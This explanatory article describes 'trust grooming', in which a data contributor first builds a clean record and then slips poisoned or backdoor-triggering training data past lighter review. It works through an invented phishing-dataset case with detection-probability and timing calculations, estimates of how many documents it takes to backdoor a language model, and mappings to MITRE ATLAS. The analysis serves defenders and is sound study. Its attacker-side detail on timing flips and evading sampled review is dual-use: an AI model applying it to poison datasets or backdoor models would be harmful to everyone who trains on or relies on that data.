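# Trust grooming: data poisoning by contributors who first build a clean record

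## What is trust grooming?

Trust grooming is a way of attacking machine-learning models through their training data. The attacker submits good data for a long time, earns the lighter checks that data collectors reserve for proven contributors, and then uses that standing to get harmful data accepted.

A group of volunteers maintains a shared dataset of emails labelled "phishing" or "legitimate", which companies download to train their mail filters. A new contributor, Dana, starts sending a batch of 200 labelled emails every week. The volunteers read all 200, as they do for any newcomer. Her labels are right, and some of her emails are of kinds the dataset lacked. After six months the volunteers put Dana on light review, which means they read ten random emails from each batch and accept the rest unread. Dana sends good batches for another six months. Then, in week 53, she includes ten phishing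 emails labelled "legitimate", all with the same odd phrase in the footer. The volunteers' sample has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all ten. It does miss them, and the volunteers accept the batch. When the companies next retrain their filters, the filters learn to treat messages containing that phrase as safe.

Dana is a *source*, meaning any party whose data enters the pipeline. A source can also be a website, a commercial vendor or an automatic data feed. Her first 52 weeks are the *clean phase*, when the attacker submits only good data. Week 53 is the *flip*, when the attacker starts to submit poisoned data, and the ten mislabelled emails are the *payload*, the poisoned data that arrives after the flip. The clean phase reduced the *scrutiny* Dana received, meaning the share of a source's submissions that someone checks and how closely they check them. Under full review, a volunteer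 would have read all ten emails, and a phishing email marked "legitimate" is not hard to spot. Her earlier work was still useful, since a company that trained its filter on the first year's data alone would have had a better filter because of it.

### Pipelines, poisoning and backdoors

A training-data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw material into a trained model. The first step is collection. Ideally developers would gather and label their data in a controlled setting, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that many cannot afford to, so they take data from the internet or outside vendors. Programs then filter out duplicates, broken files and unwanted material, and people or other models review some of what remains. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the data. Developers can train a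 model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset. They test the result on examples they held back and, if it does well, put it to use. Retraining repeats these steps on newer data.

Retraining gives an attacker more than one chance to poison a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of cyberattack detectors in industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift, and an attacker who feeds in the right false readings during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can be poisoned at several stages within a single round of training. They go through pre-training on huge amounts of text, then fine-tuning, then a stage that fits them to people's preferences, and *Data Poisoning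 in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats each stage as a separate place for poison to enter.

Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every sample in a large training set, so someone has to decide which samples to inspect, and trusting sources that have behaved well in the past is an easy way to decide. A wrong decision can also affect others who use the data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an attacker who quietly alters a small portion of a shared dataset can affect every system that developers train on it. In the invented case, the companies depend on a decision about Dana that they had no part in and probably don't know about.

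In federated learning, by contrast, many participants (clients) train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them. A client can train on poisoned data or tamper with its update directly. NIST calls the second attack "model poisoning".

Data poisoning means adding or modifying training data to change how the resulting model behaves. An evasion attack instead leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input when the model is used. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods people with spam mentioning a rival's name, until their spam filters learn to associate the name with spam and discard the rival's real messages.

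Attackers poison models for different purposes. Some want to make the model worse at everything, so that its owners can no longer use it. According to NIST, doing this by simply mislabelling examples may require poisoning a large share of the training set. The owners can also usually see the damage in their ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong about a few particular inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier worked normally on ordinary pictures but misread any picture with the patch, so that it classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Testing on ordinary held-back data does not expose a backdoor, because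 those data do not contain the trigger.

Trust grooming doesn't have to involve a backdoor, but the two suit each other. An attacker who has spent a year earning trust stands to lose it as soon as someone notices the payload, and a payload that lowers overall accuracy is more likely to be noticed. A backdoor can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it. To use it, the attacker must be able to show the trigger to the finished model, which is no obstacle with a mail filter because anyone can send an email.

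### Other names for the same pattern

"Trust grooming" is not an established name. People in several fields have described the pattern, and each field has its own word for it.

The oldest discussions concern reputation systems, which score each member of a marketplace or network on past behaviour, as eBay's feedback does for sellers. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, use the word "traitors" for members who behave honestly at first to build a good reputation and then abuse it. They also explain that if a system counts only complaints, a newcomer has the same score as someone with years of good conduct, so an attacker gains nothing by behaving well first. An attacker may have to do so only if good conduct raises the score. Similarly, if a training-data pipeline checked everyone equally, Dana would have no reason to spend a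 year on good emails.

Research on trust in computer networks describes a similar tactic, the *on-off attack*. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) sets out attacks on trust scores, and defences against them, for networks whose devices relay one another's traffic. *DGTEN* (Usman and Lee, 2025), which presents a system for predicting who will trust whom, defines an on-off attacker as one who alternates honest and dishonest actions to avoid detection while keeping a good reputation. In its simulation, which uses records of Bitcoin traders rating each other, the attackers spread false distrust about a tenth of the well-regarded traders in one time step and do nothing in the next. Trust grooming differs in that the attacker doesn't have to return to good behaviour. An on-off attacker does so because they will need the score again, but Dana can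 act dishonestly once and leave, because the ten emails stay in the dataset.

The usual term in software is *rug pull*, which means publishing a harmless component, gaining users, and then replacing it with a malicious version. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, applies the term to AI components, including datasets. A companion entry, *AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation*, covers building a credible history beforehand. The best-known software case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, which came after two years of legitimate contributions, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). The term "reputation farming" fits less well. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, reports on accounts that inflate their standing through activity on discussions that are already closed.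 A careful look at such an account's record could reveal that its standing is hollow, while Dana's record would hold up to the same scrutiny.

Federated learning has no single term for trust grooming. Clients that turn malicious are called "benign-then-malicious" or "sleepers", and the test of a defence called *KeTS* (2025) includes an attacker who sends malicious updates only after training has begun. "Sleeper" is confusing because researchers also use it for a model with a hidden backdoor. Trust grooming refers to the contributor's delayed attack, whether or not the model ends up with a backdoor.

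This pattern has different names in different fields, and most experiments on it come from marketplaces, federated learning and software. Few concern people who contribute to a dataset. A marketplace score summarizes dealings between people, and a federated server receives model updates instead of data, so applying findings from either to a batch of emails requires justification.

### What trust grooming is not

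In trust grooming, an attacker first contributes harmless data to earn the trust that later lets poisoned data in. Four other practices resemble it, and defenders who confuse them with it will misdirect their effort.

Of the related practices, "LLM grooming" has the most similar name but is the least like trust grooming. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that exposes disinformation, uses the term for flooding the web with propaganda so that large language models absorb it. Its main example is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* reports that the network has 182 domains and subdomains aimed at 74 or more countries and regions, with very little sign of human readers. An audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's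 content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, though its presence there doesn't show that it changes a model. The sites publish propaganda from the start and rely on volume, rather than first winning a reviewer's trust with clean data. A developer can respond by blocking the domains or removing near-copies, but neither step affects a contributor like Dana, who sends modest amounts of original and mostly excellent data.

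Instead of taking the time to build a clean record, an attacker can buy or steal an identity that somebody else made reputable. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever owns an address controls what developers download from it. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, earlier researchers showed that an adversary could have controlled 0.01 per cent of such a dataset, for instance LAION-400M, by buying domains on the list whose registration had expired. Similarly, *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, a study of the code-hosting site GitHub, identified 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim to take credit for other people's past work.

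When an account changes hands, its submissions may look the same to a reviewer as those in trust grooming, a run of good data and then bad. But the change of hands can leave traces, such as a new domain registration or a login from a new place. Dana's account never changes hands, so stronger identity checks would only confirm Dana's identity. A contributor who works in good faith for a year and then starts submitting bad data, out of anger or for a bribe, is harder to classify. Strictly, this is not grooming, because no one planned the betrayal while earning the trust. The record looks the same in both cases, so a defence has to cover both.

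The "boiling frog" attack raises the amount of poison gradually, so that each step looks normal beside the one before. Usman and Lee simulate a similar attack, which they call slow poisoning, again on trust ratings rather than training data. Their attackers add false praise for badly rated traders, and the share of those traders who receive it rises linearly to a maximum of 15 per cent. Over ten time steps, that would mean up to 1.5 per cent in the first and 3 per cent in the second. A boiling frog attacker is dishonest from the first step and gradually changes what the defender considers normal data, while Dana changes how much the volunteers check. Comparing a batch with the source's own distant past is a sensible check against both attacks, whereas comparing it with last week's batch may catch an abrupt change but miss a slow one. An attacker could also combine the two by earning trust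 first and then adding poison gradually.

Clean-label poisoning causes the most confusion because it uses "clean" differently. A clean-label sample is correctly labeled but already malicious. The typical attacker controls the examples but not the labels. In NIST's malware detection example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus tools then label it. The attacker therefore alters the content subtly, so a person who checks the label against the sample sees nothing wrong. By contrast, the samples in a clean phase are harmless to train on.

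Clean-label poisoning describes a kind of sample and trust grooming describes a history of conduct, so one attack can be both. Dana's ten emails had false labels, so the attack depended on nobody reading them. Clean-label samples could have passed even a volunteer who read all ten, so an attacker who uses them relies less on light review. A trusted position is still useful, because clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to work, as NIST notes, and a source whose batches go largely unread can supply more of them.

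## How do training-data pipelines come to trust a source?

Pipelines trust sources because their operators cannot check everything that comes in. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At one minute per file, reviewing them all by hand would take nearly 1,200 people working eight-hour days. Volunteer projects run out of reviewers at much lower volumes. Around 2007, Wikipedia had a backlog of 20,000 to 30,000 unreviewed new pages, and a page that nobody had reviewed after 30 days stayed in the encyclopedia, according to its community newspaper, The Signpost (2018).

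A contributor's record helps predict where mistakes will be, because most people who send good data for a year are honest. They care about the dataset or want to keep getting paid, so an hour spent rereading their work will usually turn up fewer mistakes than an hour spent on a newcomer's. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trust as one party's belief that another will act as expected "even without direct monitoring". Data pipelines trust contributors largely to reduce that monitoring.

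A good record can get a source admitted to the pipeline, reduce later checks on it, increase the weight given to its data, and allow it to change data that the pipeline has already accepted. Few pipelines grant all four privileges, and some grant one by default, without anyone having decided to.

### Admission

People can edit most Wikipedia pages without an account, and accounts gain further rights automatically. Wikipedia's user access levels page sets one threshold at 4 days and 10 edits and a higher one at 30 days and 500 edits. These thresholds slow down vandals who want to act quickly, but they don't measure the quality of edits, so a patient contributor can pass them through ordinary editing.

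Companies that buy data rely on the seller's description and a sample. Wu and Konstantinidis write that the buyer usually finds a dataset in a catalogue, often asks for a sample to test, signs an agreement and receives access to the rest. They also surveyed reputation-scoring systems and found that most rate how a party behaves and overlook the quality of the data it shares. A vendor could therefore earn a high score by delivering on time and keeping to its contracts, even if nobody had checked its labels.

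Researchers have tested admission rules most closely for paid annotators. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, "requesters" post work such as labelling comments, then approve or reject each submission. They can restrict a job to workers who have completed a certain number of tasks and whose approval rate, the share of their past tasks that requesters approved, is high enough. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that the recommended minimum rose from a 95 per cent approval rate and 500 completed tasks to 99 per cent and 2,500.

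Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) found in *Brexit Means Brexit* that requiring a high approval rate did not keep out careless workers. They hired workers to label Reddit posts and comments as for Brexit, against it or neither. Eight workers labelled each text, and the researchers measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority's. In trial batches of 200 texts, raising the minimum from 96 per cent approval and 100 tasks to 98 per cent and 1,000 tasks increased agreement from 0.716 to 0.748, and limiting workers to four English-speaking countries increased it to 0.798. Under the same rules, agreement in the first two full batches of 1,000 texts was only 0.746 and 0.710. A few prolific workers, all of whom had met the 98 per cent minimum, were labelling without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule.

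Rizoiu and colleagues blame inflated ratings. Workers review requesters on public sites, and many requesters are reluctant to reject bad work for fear of a bad review, so careless workers keep high approval rates. The researchers then measured how often each worker agreed with the other seven. They discarded the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than a quarter of the time and had those texts relabelled, which raised agreement in the two batches to 0.87 and 0.91. After that, they used an allowlist of workers who had already given them at least 20 labels and matched the majority at least half the time.

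Their bar may have been slightly too low. According to *A panel for lemons?*, a study of Mechanical Turk's ratings, requesters are so generous that the ratings barely distinguish workers except at the very top, and 99 per cent is a better cut-off than 95. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports a test of workers in 15 bands of approval rate and experience, in which those with approval rates below 99 per cent did substantially worse work. A 99 per cent rule might therefore have kept out some of the workers who spoiled the Brexit batches, but it would also have kept out honest beginners. A worker with one rejection in their first 50 tasks has a rate of 98 per cent and must reach 100 tasks without another rejection to get back to 99.

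These workers wanted to be paid for as little effort as possible, not to poison the data, and the bar still admitted them. Someone who deliberately did good work for 2,500 tasks would clear even the strictest of these bars. They would also earn a place on the researchers' allowlist, which is based on the quality of past labels.

### Lighter scrutiny

The volunteers in the phishing example went from reading all 200 of Dana's weekly emails to reading ten. Wikipedia has a formal version of this step. Its patrollers check new pages, including redirects, which only forward the reader from one title to another. According to Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Reviewers/Redirect autopatrol* page, the system marks redirects as checked when they come from some users with a long record of uncontroversial redirects, so patrollers can work on articles instead. The privilege covers only redirects, so these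 users' articles still join the queue.

In malware detection, programs do most of the checking. In a process called continuous ingestion, new files keep arriving from outside feeds, and a filter labels each one as harmless or malicious or sets it aside for an analyst. The labelled files join the training set, and the detector retrains on it. Dolejš and colleagues built a small version of this pipeline with 12,500 files. They used 40 per cent to train the detector, 20 per cent to train the filter, 20 per cent as the incoming feed and the rest for testing. The detector caught 94.7 per cent of the malware in the test files, a figure known as recall.

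The researchers then added slightly altered malicious files labelled "benign". With a poison share of 2.85 per cent, recall fell to 86.0 per cent, so the retrained detector missed 14 per cent of malware, up from about 5 per cent. False alarms on harmless files also fell, from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent, so an operator who mainly heard complaints about false alarms might have thought the update was an improvement. More heavily altered files did much less harm, with recall staying around 93 per cent, even though they made up a larger share, up to 6.7 per cent, so the amount of poison alone is a poor guide to the damage.

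Performance remained stable when the same kinds of files went in with correct labels, so the harm came from the labels. This suggests that accepting a feed's labels is much riskier than accepting its files. A defender who labels every file independently still has to worry about clean-label poisoning, but malware can't enter the training data as harmless just because a feed labeled it that way.

The filter tested by Dolejš and colleagues shows why operators are tempted to exempt some feeds from filtering. It accepted a file only when three models, each examining different aspects of the file, all agreed. It stopped 95.6 per cent of the most heavily altered poison, though those files were not the most damaging. It also rejected 15.5 per cent of the legitimate data. At that rate, a company receiving 560,000 files a day would have about 87,000 to recheck or discard, and an obvious way to reduce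 that number would be to exempt feeds that had never caused trouble. The study did not test such an exemption, and its poison arrived in a single round from a feed with no history.

### Greater weight

When several people label the same item, a pipeline can combine their answers into one label by counting every vote equally or by giving more weight to voters judged reliable. *PhishChain* (2022) describes a prototype blocklist whose users vote on whether a web address is a phishing site. Users earn skill points for taking part and for labelling accurately, and an algorithm estimates the true label from the pattern of votes. One address's score fell from 0.64 after its third vote to 0.35 after its fourth, but it still counted as phishing because any score above zero does.

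Many algorithms use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, so they trust people who label as others do. Della Penna and Reid (2012) proved in *Crowd & Prejudice* that this can fail even when the crowd includes knowledgeable people. In their model, everyone shares a "prejudice", a hunch that carries no information about the right answer. Informed labellers also receive an informative signal, and everyone wants the system to rate them as informed. Suppose people must translate a foreign word that sounds like a familiar word in their own language. A bilingual worker who knows that the resemblance is misleading, but expects everyone else to go by the sound, gets the best rating by giving the same wrong translation. Everyone reporting the prejudice is an equilibrium, because nobody then gains by switching to the truth.

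The proof compares two crowds. In one, all the labellers are informed and truthful. In the other, they all report the prejudice, which is distributed exactly as the truth was for the first crowd. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two sets of reports, so it must rate both crowds as informed or neither, and either way it is wrong about one of them.

Adding a small set of items with known answers, called gold data, improves a pipeline that weights its annotators, because the weights then depend on being right. The system can spot people who contradict the known answers, then judge others by whether they agree with those it has already identified, as long as enough of their items overlap. This doesn't stop trust grooming, because an attacker in the clean phase answers the gold items correctly along with everything else and gains weight.

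Wu and Konstantinidis note that reputation scores can also determine how much weight a whole source gets when a company merges datasets, and which clients take part in federated learning. The results on labelling apply only loosely to federated learning, because a model update has no single known answer to check it against.

### The right to change accepted data

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose text often ends up in language-model training data. Its users earn reputation points that unlock privileges. A user with 2,000 points can edit any question or answer on the site, according to Physics Stack Exchange, while edits by users with fewer points wait for approval. Each approved edit earns two points, up to a total of 1,000. On Stack Overflow's product for private teams, the threshold is 1,000 points, and the company describes people above it as trusted community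 members who can skip review. Someone can earn most of these points by writing good answers and then use the editing privilege to rewrite other people's.

Dataset repositories give the same power to whoever maintains a dataset. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, keeps each dataset as a series of versions. Its *Datasets documentation* explains that the loading software fetches the version called "main" unless the user names another. "Main" changes whenever the maintainer updates the dataset. A user can instead "pin" the dataset to an exact version by giving its commit hash, a fingerprint of the contents. Hugging Face's introduction to the software, *HuggingFace community-driven open-source library of datasets*, asks users to pin datasets that come with their own loading scripts, because a script could run harmful code on the user's machine. Altered labels in an ordinary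 data file run no code, but they reach every user who hasn't pinned the dataset in the same way.

Models have the same weakness. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software built on language models, warns against calling a model by a general name that its provider can point at a newer version. The provider may then change the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety filters, which changes how the user's product behaves even though its code is the same. The paper recommends naming a fixed version and checking each update before adopting it. However, pinning a dataset to a fixed version means missing later corrections, and someone who retrains a phishing filter every month does so to get the newest examples.

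This power can undo earlier checks, because a review covers the data only as it stood at the time. Suppose the volunteers made Dana a maintainer and let her edit the published dataset directly. She could then change the labels on emails that someone had read in full during her first months, or on emails that other people had sent.

Website owners decide what any dataset will collect when it crawls their pages again, and they don't need to build a clean record first.

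### How much trust is worth

One way to measure trust is the *inclusion probability*, the chance that a submitted or planted item ends up in the final training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for comments that strangers leave on web pages, using a method called HalfLife. The researchers placed test comments in saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, so nothing went onto a live site.

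A comment has to get through three stages. The page must have a place for comments, and the researchers found one on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages. The comment must still be there after software has stripped the page down to its main text, which happened 71.9 per cent of the time. The page must then pass the filters that developers use to clean web text. These reject pages by rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses, then pages that are not in English, then pages that a quality classifier scores too low. Only 5.5 per cent of the pages passed all of them. Multiplying the three figures gives the inclusion probability:

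0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

The number of attempts an attacker needs to get *n* documents into the training set is about *n* divided by the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues set *n* at 250, the number of poisoned documents that earlier experimenters found sufficient to plant a backdoor in a pretrained language model. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, the attacker needs about 190,000 attempts. If a pipeline accepts a source's documents almost without filtering, the probability is close to 1 and the source needs about 250. On these numbers, trust reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about 760.

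That factor depends on what counts as an attempt. The 190,000 includes attempts on pages with no comment section, which are 96.6 per cent of the total. If only pages with a comment section count, the inclusion probability is about 4 per cent and 250 documents take about 6,300 attempts, which cuts the advantage of trust to a factor of 25. However, fewer than a quarter of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues catalogued (84,429 of 372,883) accept posts from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need roughly 820,000 attempts instead of 190,000. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and the researchers tested only one set of filters, from the open dataset Dolma 3. The figure for a trusted source is an assumption, but it can't fall below 250 and rises only to 500 if the pipeline rejects half of what the source sends.

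Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, so the filters were not recognising malicious comments. They score each page as a whole, so a comment on a well-written English page is accepted along with the article above it. In effect, the commenter benefits from the site owner's standing. This works only if the crawler saves the comment's text. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, which outsiders can likewise place on other people's pages, and found that none of the advertisers' text was saved.

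An attacker also risks more with a trusted source than with anonymous comments. If a comment doesn't get into the training data, the attacker loses almost nothing, and a program can post the next one. A trusted source takes months of useful work to build, and its 250 documents all arrive under one name, so a reviewer who recognises one as poisoned knows where to look for the rest.

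## What are the phases of the attack?

Trust grooming has five phases: entry, the clean phase, promotion, the flip and the aftermath. The attacker controls every phase except promotion, when the pipeline grants a source more trust. The people who run the pipeline decide that, and the attacker can only behave well and wait.

### Entry

The attacker needs an account or a contract to get in, and enough knowledge of the subject to do the work properly. Joining a volunteer project takes a few minutes. Becoming a commercial vendor requires a registered company, a bank account and some customers, and leaves far more evidence of the attacker's identity.

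When Dana joins, the volunteers see a name, an email address and a first batch of emails, all of which could equally belong to an honest newcomer. They could keep her out by closing the dataset to new people, but they would also lose all future honest contributors. Entry is therefore a poor time to stop the attack, but it is a good time to find out who Dana is. If the volunteers never learn that, they can do little to her later except close her account.

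### The clean phase

The attacker now needs a steady supply of good data. In 52 weeks Dana labels 10,400 emails, or 1,040 for each poisoned one she will eventually send. At half a minute per email, that takes about 87 hours. A language model could do most of the labelling, so the workload may not deter attackers for much longer. The long wait still does, because the volunteers promote people based on months of batches, however quickly someone produced them.

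The volunteers can't find anything wrong with the emails because there is nothing wrong with them yet. They may learn more by asking where the emails come from. Someone who sends 200 new emails every week should be able to explain how they get them, for instance by running a company's mail server. The volunteers might catch a made-up explanation while all the labels are still correct, but an attacker who really does run a mail server can answer truthfully.

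The volunteers also have little reason to stop this phase, because if Dana loses interest after eight months, they still have eight months of free work.

### Promotion

The attacker must meet the pipeline's conditions for trust and know when the pipeline has granted it. Wikipedia publishes its thresholds. The phishing volunteers might tell Dana about her new status to thank her, or she might notice that they now accept her batches within an hour instead of three days. Keeping the promotion secret would make the attack only somewhat harder to time.

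Promotion requires no work from the attacker beyond the clean phase. The defenders carry it out, so they can see all of it and record who promoted whom, when and on what evidence. They can also prevent it by not promoting anyone, but for Dana alone that would have meant reading another 190 emails a week, or 4,940 over the second half of the year. The volunteers would have had to do the same for every other contributor with a good record, nearly all of them honest.

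### The flip

For the flip, the attacker needs a payload and an ordinary-looking batch to put it in, and risks losing a year's standing. The volunteers' random sample has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of Dana's ten mislabelled emails.

When the sample does include a poisoned email, it includes only one about four times out of five. In that case, a volunteer who corrects the label and moves on leaves nine poisoned emails in the dataset, while a volunteer who reads the rest of the batch finds all ten and the odd phrase they share.

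A single wrong label is poor evidence of malice. Suppose an honest contributor gets one label in 200 wrong. In half a year of light review, the volunteers read 260 of that person's emails and have a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. They can't expel people for that, but they can read the whole batch whenever they find a mistake in the sample. For the honest contributor, this rule would add about 240 emails to the volunteers' reading every half-year, a twentieth of what full review would add. It doesn't improve the 41 per cent chance of noticing something, but it ensures that the volunteers read the rest of the batch when they do. Defenders can also compare each batch with the source's earlier ones.

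### The aftermath

Once the poisoned data is in the dataset, the attacker can leave, go back to contributing clean data or, if someone finds the poison, deny having meant any harm.

Leaving takes no effort and attracts little attention, because volunteers drop out of projects all the time. Going back to good behaviour takes more work, but it keeps the attacker's access for another attempt, and every good week makes the bad one look more like an exception. Denial can work because honest people make mistakes too. Dana could blame a tired evening for ten wrong labels in 200, which is ten times the error rate of the honest contributor above, but the shared phrase would be difficult to explain. Attackers can use the same excuse in software. *Open-Source Library Manipulation*, by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, says that people who plant malicious code in shared libraries will prefer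 flaws they can pass off as accidents.

By this stage, closing Dana's account no longer stops the attack, because her emails are still in the dataset and companies have already trained filters on them. Deleting the emails doesn't change those filters. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI usually called ATLAS, warns that a model may keep the behaviour after the poisoned data is gone. The volunteers can at least tell the companies which emails to remove before retraining, if they have been recording who sent each one from the start.

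### A simple formal version

Probability notation makes it easier to see why early checks fail. Let *H* be the distribution of an honest source's submissions, meaning a description of which items the source tends to send, with which labels, and how often. Let *P* be the distribution of poisoned items, *T* the time of the flip and *ε* the share of submissions that are poisoned after it. The attacker's submissions are then drawn as follows:

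- before *T*, from *H*
- from *T* onwards, from (1 − *ε*) × *H* + *ε* × *P*

For Dana, *T* is week 53 and *ε* is 10 out of 200, or 0.05.

An admission check passes or fails a source based on its first submissions. An attacker draws all of these from *H*, as an honest source does, so it passes with the same probability as an honest source of the same quality. Making the check longer or stricter changes this probability equally for both.

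A stricter check can increase the attackers' share of the people it admits. Suppose 1,000 people apply to label data and one of them is a careful attacker. If a test turns away 300 careless applicants, the attacker is one of the remaining 700. The test is still worth having because careless labels also do harm.

The argument applies to any check that uses only submissions made before *T*, including a check in week 52. It depends on the attacker's clean data being as good as an honest source's, since a poor imitation could fail the check. It does not cover evidence from outside the data, such as an identity document or a strange login.

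### Choosing the moment

Waiting longer helps an attacker only if the project can still give them more trust. Dana moved to light review after 26 weeks. She labelled another 5,200 emails over the next 26 weeks, but this didn't reduce the scrutiny any further. The extra work would make sense if the volunteers watched newly promoted people closely for a while, or if she hoped to become a maintainer, with the right to change data that others had sent.

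Waiting also gives the pipeline time to change. A new coordinator might bring back full review, the volunteers might install an automatic filter, or the companies might switch to another dataset. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month of a change that ruins the plan. The plan then has an 89 per cent chance of surviving six months, 78 per cent of surviving a year and 62 per cent of surviving two. Multiplying by the 59 per cent chance that the sample misses all ten emails gives the overall chance that the batch gets through:

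flip after six months: 0.89 × 0.59 ≈ 0.52

flip after a year: 0.78 × 0.59 ≈ 0.46

On these assumptions, the extra six months double the attacker's work and lower the chance of success. Some changes would help the attacker, such as half the volunteers leaving, so the real risk of waiting could be smaller. Still, when a pipeline grants trust in steps, the period just after a step is a natural time for a flip, so defenders have good reason to keep checking a contributor's work closely for a few weeks after promoting them. An attacker who knows about this scrutiny can wait until it ends, but that takes more work and leaves more time for conditions to change.

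Training sets the other deadline. Developers usually freeze the data, which means they copy the dataset on a certain date and train on that copy. Poison that arrives after that date has no effect until the next copy. If companies retrain their phishing filters monthly, a model learns from Dana's ten emails two weeks after they arrive, on average. If they retrained yearly, the average delay would be six months, and anyone who used the dataset in that time might spot the emails.

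Poisoning one particular large model is harder, because the attacker must start the clean phase many months before a data freeze whose date the developer may never announce. An attacker who switches to poison too late misses the model, while switching too early gives others more time to find the poison. Timing matters less for datasets used in frequent retraining, since an attacker who misses one copy can wait a few weeks for the next. Companies that pin an old version of a dataset don't receive the poison until they update.

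### Sudden, gradual and alternating flips

In the formal version, *ε* jumps from zero to a fixed value, but an attacker could also raise it slowly or switch it on and off. The same ten mislabelled emails could come in batches of 200, with ten emails sampled from each.

| Pattern | Poisoned emails per week | Chance that the samples miss all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 10 | 59% |
| Gradual | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
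| Alternating | 5, 0, 5 | 60% |

Random sampling works about equally well against all three patterns, because its chance of finding a poisoned email depends almost entirely on how many there are and what share of all emails someone reads. The pattern matters more for other kinds of check.

A sudden flip produces the largest difference between one batch and the next, with 5 per cent of labels wrong after a year of almost none. But the attack lasts only one batch, so the volunteers have only that batch in which to notice the change. The gradual flip is a boiling frog attack that begins after the clean phase. It starts at half a per cent, the error rate of the honest contributor above, and rises by half a point a week. Because it takes four weeks, a volunteer who gets suspicious in the second week can close the account before the attacker submits the seven emails planned for the third and fourth.

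Alternating between good and bad weeks is called the on-off attack in research on reputation systems, and it works best against scores that average over a long period. Suppose the volunteers kept a source on light review if at least 98 per cent of its sampled labels from the past 26 weeks were correct. The sample for that period is 260 emails, so they could find five mistakes and the source would still score 98.1 per cent. The good weeks keep the average up, but they don't help the attacker against a rule that reacts to each mistake.

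Dana has little reason to alternate between clean and poisoned contributions, because the poison stays in the dataset after a single switch. A malicious client in federated learning has more reason to alternate, because the server uses each update only once and later rounds of honest training can weaken the effect of a poisoned one.

### How MITRE classifies the phases

Security teams often build their threat models from MITRE's catalogues. One of these, ATLAS, groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, which are goals such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. Each phase of trust grooming resembles an entry in ATLAS, but several are a poor fit.

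| Phase | Nearest ATLAS entry | How well it fits a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | Well: it covers creating accounts with any service |
| Clean phase and promotion | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) | Partly: the reputation belongs to a publisher |
| Flip | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Partly: the attacker updates their own component |
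| Payload | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Partly: the attacker publishes a whole dataset |
| Aftermath | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Well: it covers added samples, changed labels and lasting effects |

Older documents list the payload as AML.T0019 in MITRE ATLAS. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* still shows the old text for that entry, which covers new datasets and poisoned copies of existing ones. The July 2026 release of ATLAS no longer lists AML.T0019 and puts datasets under a wider entry that also includes models and tools for AI agents.

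The entries on reputation inflation and rug pulls describe people who publish their own projects and gain their reputation from downloads, GitHub stars and other projects that depend on theirs. Dana has none of these. Her reputation comes from volunteers who read her work and found it correct, so a search for faked popularity would find nothing.

The checks also happen at different times. According to MITRE D3FEND, which reproduces the ATLAS entries, a rug pull can succeed because people often examine a component most closely when they first consider using it. But a contributor's work arrives in new batches that somebody can check every week. Dana therefore needs a promotion to reduce the checking, whereas the publisher of a component may only have to wait until a single check is over. If the maintainers of a shared dataset keep checking, they get more chances to catch a flip than the users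 of a published component do.

MITRE's *Data*, the ATLAS entry on compromised data supplies, is closer to the contributor's case. It covers attacks on private datasets in which someone changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces. But it doesn't mention building a clean record first, and an attacker could change labels on the first day of the contract.

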